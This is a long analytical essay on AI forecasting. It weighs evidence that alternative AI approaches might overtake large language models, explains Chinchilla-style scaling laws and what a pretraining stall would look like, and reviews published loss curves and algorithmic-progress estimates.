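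The weakness in complex scenes matters for the question of scaling because networks pretrained on many images still help there. Meta's larger V-JEPA 2 also depends on large-scale pretraining. According to Transformer, a robot using it could move objects it had never seen before. The robot training used only about 62 hours of data, but it came after pretraining on more than a million hours of video. The model's design differs from an LLM's, but its training follows a similar pattern of broad pretraining followed by a little specialised data.

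Both supporters and critics of Yann LeCun could cite the preprints his circle released in late May. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the preprints supported JEPA's training target but found that current models remain brittle. For now, planning with such models works mainly on fairly short, specific tasks.

### Ranking the evidence

The next table ranks what a venture can produce, from weakest to strongest, as evidence that it has found a better way to learn.

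| Evidence | An example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Flapping Airplanes' $1 billion | A tiny chance of success can justify it |
| Hires | Ineffable's six "cofounders" | Colleagues often share the same beliefs |
| A demonstration | Unreasonable Labs' lattice | No control, and possibly the best of many attempts |
| The venture's own benchmark | AXIOM's ten games | The developer chose the tasks and the rivals |
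| An outside test | ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model | A real score can have a different cause from the advertised one |
| Independent replication, with ablations | None known for the eight ventures | Slow, and needs published code |

Funding comes last because venture investors can rationally back these companies while expecting nearly all of them to fail. Suppose an investor thinks the company behind the successor to LLMs would be worth $6 trillion. A company with a one-in-1,000 chance of being that successor's developer is then fairly valued at $6 billion, ignoring the wait and later fundraising. Three large funding rounds also don't provide three times as much evidence as one, since the companies are betting on different methods and most of those methods must lose if one wins.

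Hires are a slightly better sign than investment, because experienced researchers know things that investors do not and give up well-paid jobs. Four of Ineffable's six new "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Kahn also describes a wider wave of departures from DeepMind and a perception that it is struggling, which would help Ineffable recruit people regardless of what they thought of reinforcement learning. Established labs also hire for the same purpose. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures.

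The table omits paid use because sales are poor evidence of a new learning method. Customers care whether a product works, not which component makes it work. Sales are excellent evidence of replacement, however, if they come at the expense of LLMs. VERSES has some paying customers. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) gives its revenue as $100,700 in the quarter to September 2025, against a net loss of $9.87 million. Revenue rose to $417,932 the next quarter, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*, which also mentions recurring revenue from a global asset manager. That is an impressive percentage increase, but the total is far too small to suggest that anyone is switching away from LLMs.

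Praise from experts is harder to interpret. TipRanks' *VERSES announces third party recognition for digital brain* relays Chollet's opinion that AXIOM is "very original" and addresses problems he considers important. Chollet knows the field well, but he was judging the idea and had not tested it. He also has a reason to welcome alternatives to LLMs, since he is building one at Ndea. The same caution would apply if Ndea did well on ARC-AGI, because its founders created the ARC Prize and have spent years thinking about which methods work on the benchmark's puzzles. A good score from Ndea on somebody else's test would be stronger evidence.

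### The butterfly-wing lattice

In Unreasonable Labs' best-known demonstration, an engineer wanted a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, properties that seldom go together. The company says its platform proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked. This looks like the kind of invention that Cao believes an LLM alone can't produce.

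Two journalists at Transformer then separately gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial LLM, and got printable files for something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on butterfly-inspired lattices for decades, so the idea was probably in the model's training data.

The effect on a forecast is large. Suppose the design had an 80% chance of succeeding if the symbolic part of the platform adds real inventiveness, and that if it adds nothing, success depends on the LLM inside. A forecaster who thought an LLM had a 20% chance of solving the problem alone would assign the demonstration a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise the probability that the symbolic part adds inventiveness from 10% to 31%. After seeing Claude's answer, the forecaster might put the LLM's chance at 70%. The ratio would then be 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and the probability would rise only from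 10% to 11%.

The journalists' control has its own weaknesses. They judged the files by eye, without training, as they admitted, and did not report printing or testing the sheets, so Claude's lattice might snap. A proper control would involve printing both designs, measuring their weight and how far they bend before they break, and having someone compare the results without knowing which system produced which design. It would also include the platform's own LLM with the concept graph switched off, because Claude could be better or worse than that model for reasons unrelated to the graph. Even then, a single problem with a published answer is a poor test of originality. The company could give its platform and a plain LLM fifty problems whose solutions engineers had found but not yet published.

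Two people ran such a control with only a few prompts. Any demonstration in a field with a large literature should include one, run with the best LLM available that month.

### Whether people are good learners in general

Ventures that copy the brain usually assume that people are better learners than machines. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that people's advantage may be limited to "the things that are relevant in the human world". Evolution has prepared people to recognise faces and make social decisions, but this may be useless for other problems.

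If he is right, much of human sample efficiency comes from built-in assumptions that happen to be true where people live. The study by Dubey and colleagues supports this, since players took about ten times as long at a video game after its objects were redrawn to look unfamiliar. Steven Byrnes's argument from the cortex supports the opposite view, because people learned rocketry even though nothing in evolution prepared them for it. But that took many people, several centuries and a great deal of writing, so it is weak evidence that any one brain learns such subjects quickly.

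The published systems fit Marblestone's view rather well. AXIOM is built on the assumption that scenes consist of objects, and Monty on the assumption that features have fixed places in three-dimensional space. Both learn fast where their assumptions hold. Researchers could test how much AXIOM's assumption contributes by shuffling the pixels of its games, moving each to a new position that stays the same throughout. The rules of the game and the information on the screen would be unchanged, but nothing would look like an object any more. BBF and DreamerV3 would also do worse, since their image-processing layers are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, so the test should measure how much of AXIOM's lead over them remains.

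A brain-like system could therefore be very good at household robotics but mediocre at chemistry. It would overtake LLMs in the more modest senses long before it replaced them at the work that earns their developers money. Marblestone does not dismiss the approach, and he warns that an AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

### How ventures look more promising than they are

Companies can adopt a new label faster than they can develop the method it describes. In March 2026, Alexandre LeBrun, AMI Labs' chief executive, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by June LeCun was complaining that the term was "quickly becoming a buzzword". A count of world-model start-ups would have risen sharply over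 that period even without any technical progress.

"Brain-inspired" is an even looser label, because artificial neural networks have been brain-inspired since the 1950s. It describes where an idea came from, which doesn't establish that the idea produced the result. When ARC Prize ran ablations on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it found that the model's brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Such labels can also attract publicity that goes beyond the evidence. Popular Mechanics wrote that a breakthrough by VERSES "could redefine intelligence forever", and the company passed the line on to investors, although the published evidence for its system came from ten small games.

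A product that combines a new kind of AI with an LLM can mislead in another way, because its results may come from the LLM. Unreasonable Labs is open about combining the two, but a customer who sees only the output can't tell which part produced it. The product will also improve whenever its developers swap in a better LLM, so a year of rising scores could come entirely from scaling at another company. Testing the new version of the product with the old LLM would separate the effect of the better LLM from that of other changes.

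### How a real advance could stay hidden

A company can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its science. BriefGlance's company profile, *VERSES AI Inc*, reports that VERSES cut about half its staff in January 2026 and that its founders resigned by February. If so, that is bad news for VERSES's prospects, but a well-funded lab could still pursue active inference. World Labs, the world-model company founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion early in the year and agreed in September to join the chipmaker AMD. The sale proves neither a breakthrough nor a failure. World Labs (2026) explained that it needed to scale up its work and get closer to the hardware, which suggests that it expects to need a lot of compute.

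When a venture works in secret, it is hard to tell whether a lack of announcements means a lack of progress. According to Transformer, at least one start-up looking for a successor to LLMs keeps its work secret. Astera describes its teams as free from any need to secure funding, make a profit or publish. That may be good for research, but it removes the signs by which outsiders usually notice progress.

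How much a venture's silence should lower a forecast of its success depends on how soon it would have shown results if it were succeeding. Suppose a forecaster gives a venture a 10% chance of being on the right track. A venture that needs to impress investors might have a 30% chance of showing something striking within two years if it is on the right track, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Two years without such a result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95 and would lower the forecast to 7.6%. For a programme with ten years of guaranteed funding, the chances might be 10% and 2%, and the same silence would lower the forecast only to 9.3%.

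Most of these ventures are less than two years old. Ineffable was incorporated in November 2025, Flapping Airplanes started at about the same time, and George joined Astera in February 2026. Byrnes expects little visible progress until shortly before the end, but most failed research also shows little visible progress for a long time. The Thousand Brains Project and VERSES have been working longer and publish their results, so they give forecasters more evidence. Progress from them would mean Monty handling moving objects in a cluttered real room, or AXIOM learning games that VERSES didn't design.

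## What a stall in pretraining would look like

The last of the four candidate signs, falling returns to pretraining, concerns LLMs themselves. A report that pretraining has stalled can mean four different things, and in some of these cases scaling still works as researchers expect. Telling them apart requires predicting how fast returns should fall when nothing has gone wrong.

### The scaling law

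Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody could predict every word of a text.
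- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited number of tokens. B and β play the same roles as A and α.

The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at

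1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the prediction is

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training compute is about 6ND, so the second model needs a hundred times as much as the first. Its perplexity is about 6.1, compared with about 6.9 for the first.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the trillions.

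| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

A 700-billion-parameter model with a loss of 1.89 would match the corrected formula's prediction. Someone using the 2022 constants would think the loss was 0.07 too high, a gap more than half the size of the expected improvement, and might announce that scaling had failed.

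The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinchilla's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter with any of the counts.

The constants also depend on the text. Muennighoff and colleagues refitted the formula to a different collection of web pages in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and got an E of about 1.87. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code but 1.11 on a set of mathematics exercises. A loss curve is therefore informative only if every model on it is tested on the same text.

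### Four meanings of "stall"

| Meaning | What happens | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted diminishing returns | Each increase in compute lowers the loss by less | Losses on a fixed text match a curve fitted beforehand to smaller models |
| Departure from the curve | Large models do worse than the curve predicts | The gap between actual and predicted loss is larger than normal variation and recurs in new runs |
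| Data shortage | Developers run out of good new text | At equal compute, a run on new text beats a run on repeated text |
| Spending elsewhere | Pretraining compute stops growing | The lab's own figures for how it divides its compute |

Diminishing returns are easy to mistake for a stall. By the 2022 constants, every hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss above E, so the curve seems to go flat on a chart with ordinary axes. Plotting L − E against compute on logarithmic axes gives close to a straight line, but this requires a good value for E. Besiroglu and colleagues give theirs a standard error of 0.03, which is as large as all the loss above E that the corrected formula leaves for the seven-trillion-parameter model. As models improve, it therefore becomes harder to tell whether the law still holds.

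Loss may also depart from the predicted curve because the curve itself is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from very small models differed from those from larger ones, and left the problem for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that their formula predicts larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens. Training mistakes can also cause a departure. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the loss became noticeably worse when the schedule for lowering the learning rate was more than 25% too long for the run. A convincing departure would therefore have to persist when the run is repeated with better settings, and should grow steadily across several model sizes rather than appear in only one run.

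The formula cannot detect a data shortage because it treats a token as equally useful whether the model is reading it for the first time or the tenth. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separates the two cases:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

Here T is the number of tokens the model sees, including repeats, D is the number of distinct tokens, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h represent a network that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which means memorising the training text instead of learning patterns that also apply to new text. The overfitting part grows with the network and shrinks as the supply of distinct text increases. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues observed overfitting when they trained 300-million-parameter models repeatedly on the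 same 200 million tokens. The loss on new text fell at first but then rose.

A data shortage need not be permanent. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also states that compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, but reports that a strong penalty on large parameter values reduces overfitting by about 70%. If a method like that restores the gains, the problem was how developers used the text, not LLMs as such.

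The last possibility is that the lab is spending its compute elsewhere. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on data that other models generate. A lab that moves its new chips to those stages will see little change in its pretraining loss, even if more pretraining would have lowered it. Outsiders can rarely check this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its losses but wanted to see them plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without compute figures, nobody can tell whether a flat stretch means that scaling failed or that the lab didn't try it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how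 they allocate compute, which would help settle the question.

### Why loss, test scores and usefulness diverge

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens matter little to whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a better model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 5% to 37%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, but the average loss falls by only 0.002.

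Test scores lose information in a different way. Bradley, Biderman, Koyejo and co-authors (2024) show that turning a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score takes several steps, each of which weakens the link with scale. A model that assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one gets no marks. If more training raises the right answer to 39% and leaves the wrong one at 40%, the loss on that question falls a great deal, but the score is still zero. The model gets full marks once the right answer passes 40%.

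Scores can also rise while pretraining loss stands still, because the loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), adds that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the loss either. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) therefore credits most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to the later stages of training. The reverse can also happen, as when OpenAI's loss later broke its trend while two indices of ability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

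Even the loss can change without any change in skill, because software can cut the same text into more or fewer tokens. A passage that takes 2,600 bits to encode has a loss of 2 bits per token if it is cut into 1,300 tokens, but only 1.44 if it is cut into 1,800. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look better than OpenAI's for this reason. Within one lab, a switch to longer tokens raises the loss per token and could hide real progress. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token avoids the problem.

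Economic usefulness also depends on reliability and price. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the job from 12% to 82%. A customer might pay a good deal for the more reliable system and nothing for the other.

A higher loss can even be worthwhile if the model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. With Chinchilla's compute, a lab could train a 14-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00, compared with Chinchilla's 1.97, but generating each token would take about a fifth of the compute. The smaller model would look slightly worse on a loss chart, though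 most customers would prefer it.

### How saturated tests imitate a plateau

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Suppose a model's ability rises in equal steps and its score follows the usual S-shaped curve. The scores might be 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The last step in ability is as large as the first, but it adds under two points to the score, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it.

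Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months on a test of reproducing research results. It also reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If METR had kept the same tasks, later models would have appeared to improve little.

Limits on compute can also make progress look stalled. Most tests of AI agents cap the compute they may use, and *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the cap changes how fast the frontier appears to move. If new models are better mainly at using long runs, a low cap will make them look much like the old ones. Anyone who sees a plateau should first try harder questions and a higher compute cap.

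### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts for better methods:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more compute an older reference method would need to get the same result. Suppose one model uses 10²⁶ calculations with the reference method, and another uses 3 × 10²⁵ with a method six times as efficient. The second has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁶, so it should be the better model despite using less than a third of the calculations. In a real case, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next roughly matched its predecessor with about a ninth of the pretraining compute. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says much the same of recent Claude models in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

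Better training methods can reduce the compute a model needs, so a fall in physical compute is poor evidence of a stall, as is a model that costs less to train than the last one. Better methods can also hide a stall. If returns to compute fell below the old curve while researchers found a more efficient method, the two effects could cancel out and leave the published losses looking normal. To separate them, a lab would have to train a series of models using only the old method, which is expensive and has little commercial value.

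Some methods help more at larger scales, so an estimate of efficiency should give the scale it applies to. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the made-up example of a mixture of experts that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

The main drawback of using effective compute to detect a changeover is that it does not distinguish a better LLM from a different kind of AI. A brain-like system that needed a thousandth of the usual compute would appear as a thousandfold gain in efficiency, so a forecaster who looked only at total effective compute could mistake the start of a changeover for an unusually good year for LLMs.

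### Why a stall is not an overtaking

The measurements that identify a stall in pretraining don't include any rival kind of AI, so a stall alone doesn't show that a rival is overtaking. Pretraining could fall below its scaling curve in a year when every alternative also failed, and AI progress as a whole would then slow down.

A shortage of chips could also cause a general slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Their compute has grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete as growing at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, including compute for experiments as well as for training. Rivals such as Ineffable Intelligence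 and the world-model companies also need large numbers of chips, so a shortage would slow them too. A system that could run on ten chips would have some advantage, but its inventors would still have to make it work.

A rival to LLMs could directly cause only one kind of stall, in which labs decide to put their resources elsewhere. If a lab quietly moved its chips from pretraining LLMs to a new learning algorithm, outsiders would see the same flat loss as if it had moved them to reinforcement learning or to serving customers. Published compute figures would distinguish these cases only if they listed each use separately.

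A rival can also overtake LLMs without any stall. Suppose an LLM's loss above E halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. A rival starts with four times as much loss above E at the same compute, but its loss above E falls to a quarter with every hundredfold increase. After one increase the rival's loss above E is twice the LLM's, and after two they are equal. Any further increase puts the rival ahead, even though the LLM has followed its own curve throughout, so a forecaster who waited for that curve to bend would miss the changeover.

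A stall and a changeover may still be related, because a stall would give labs a reason to try something else. If a confirmed departure from the curve had a 30% chance of appearing during a changeover and a 20% chance otherwise, it would raise the forecast probability of a changeover from 10% to 14%. Steven Byrnes expects a small group to find the successor whether or not LLMs are still improving. For a changeover of that kind, a departure from the curve would be about equally likely with or without it, so seeing one would barely change the forecast.

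Much better evidence would come from the rival's own loss curve, if it kept an advantage over ordinary transformers as both systems grew.

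## Whether language-model progress has stalled

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, then fell quickly. The company's models still improved greatly during that period, and no other kind of AI overtook LLMs. The stall in pretraining loss was real, but it did not mark the start of a changeover.

### The first reports

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported days later that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk that December, he predicted the end of pretraining "as we know it", because there is only one internet to train on.

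In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) noted that, apart from xAI's Grok 3, no model that a company meant to keep in service seemed to have used much more training compute than GPT-4.

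In November 2025, Sutskever called the years since 2020 an age of scaling and said the field was now back in an "age of research", though with far bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI by itself. He runs a start-up, Safe Superintelligence, that would benefit if ideas mattered more than compute, but the losses OpenAI later published support his account of the preceding two years.

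### What the published losses show

The next table lists those losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Most of the figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate values from overfeed.news.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
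|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI's best internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | Not given |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Not given |
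| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude and GPT losses cannot be compared, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured them on different text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that, for the index scores, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

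GPT-4.5 looks better in this table than its reputation suggests. It had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model up to then, and it scored ten points above GPT-4o, which also lacked training in long written reasoning. But o1, which had the same loss as GPT-4o, scored 15.5 points above it, and o3 scored 22 points above it. Reinforcement learning had become a quicker way to improve a model than a bigger pretraining run. Outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5, so they can't tell whether its loss was on the scaling curve or above it.

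The pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a straight line to each period, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year in the first and about 0.156 a year in the second. At the earlier rate, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

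One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said brought together two years of research. OpenAI also had computing power that it had not managed to use for pretraining, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs. Since GPT-4, the loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the recent rate.

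Some of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. Since the sample is OpenAI's own code, a larger share of code in the training data would lower the loss even if the model became no better at anything else. Raschka gives the choice of that share as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

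Anthropic's record is a partial check because it uses different text. The loss fell by 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by roughly 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, which is at most about one and a half times as fast. The steep part of Anthropic's curve comes from unreleased models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November. Together, the two records make it very unlikely that pretraining had reached its limit by 2025, but they are much weaker evidence that its progress has permanently sped up.

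Scores on the index did not follow the loss. OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly moved, and about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while it fell steeply. A forecaster who looked only at the loss would have seen a stall in 2024 and a sudden acceleration in 2026, even though the index rose quickly throughout. The index has limits too, since strong models saturate the tests it draws on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

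The next year should show whether OpenAI was catching up. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732. Reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the 2026 rate of improvement, or about ten months at the average rate since GPT-4.

A slower fall in loss in 2027 could also be deliberate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based on loss. Kaplan warns that, because customers don't pay for a low loss, a lab under such an agreement could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of a run. A flat loss curve would then be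 poor evidence of a technical stall.

### Gains without much bigger training runs

Kaplan also reports that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models released.

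That is remarkably little. Redwood Research cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, three years of such growth would give

2 × 10²⁵ × 4.5³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷

so a model on that trend in spring 2026 would have used nearly 20 times Anthropic's figure. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run.

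The improved methods still train an LLM on a huge body of text and then apply reinforcement learning, though a forecaster could easily mistake them for a new paradigm that doesn't rely on scaling. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Since less of it goes into any one run, outsiders who estimate scaling from the size of the largest run will miss the compute used elsewhere.

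Some of the gains come after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, pretraining accounts for about half of recent progress, but Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that closed models follow the same pattern.

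Reinforcement learning probably gave each lab one lasting increase in its rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score across the industry on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributes that change to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same technique caused this increase but reached Anthropic later.

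METR prefers another explanation for Anthropic, and attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in its research to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50% after allowing for the extra computing power that the company gave its researchers. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

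Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 46%, and doubling compute as well would double the pace. Even if AI does most of the labour, a lab still has to buy chips to test ideas.

Better pretraining still matters for reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model with a better base can do more of a problem without writing out the steps, so its written reasoning can go further. Labs therefore probably could not have obtained the abilities of 2026 by adding reinforcement learning to the base models of 2023.

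### How fast methods have improved

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, while an earlier study by Ho's team found a threefold gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain. It measures how much less compute later models need to reach a level that an earlier model reached first. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive the result. If a lab uses far more compute than necessary to reach a level, the next lab to reach it will appear to have made a large gain in efficiency.

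Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such figures mix several kinds of progress. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm after the transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Other progress came from handling longer texts, fitting the software to the hardware, and using better data. He treats both reasoning and training on human feedback as a separate category, because they changed what models could do and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

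His sanity check is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this rough breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (fitting software to hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He also suspects double counting in Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Better programming then brings it back to 60%. The lab may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumed the new chips would run at 60% has already counted that gain and should not add it again.

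Estimates of algorithmic progress over long periods can also mistake the effects of scale for better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small models accounted for little of it. Much of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. Byrnes points out that if that advantage became ten times larger as models grew, the estimate would show a tenfold algorithmic gain in years when nobody had changed the algorithm.

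Commenters found weaknesses in Byrnes's argument. One listed more than a dozen recent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a training method that may double efficiency by itself. Gundlach's team replied that their study stops in mid-2023. The same commenter showed that large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and 38% to 55% in later years, so fitting software to hardware can't explain much of the gain per calculation. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, since it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it.

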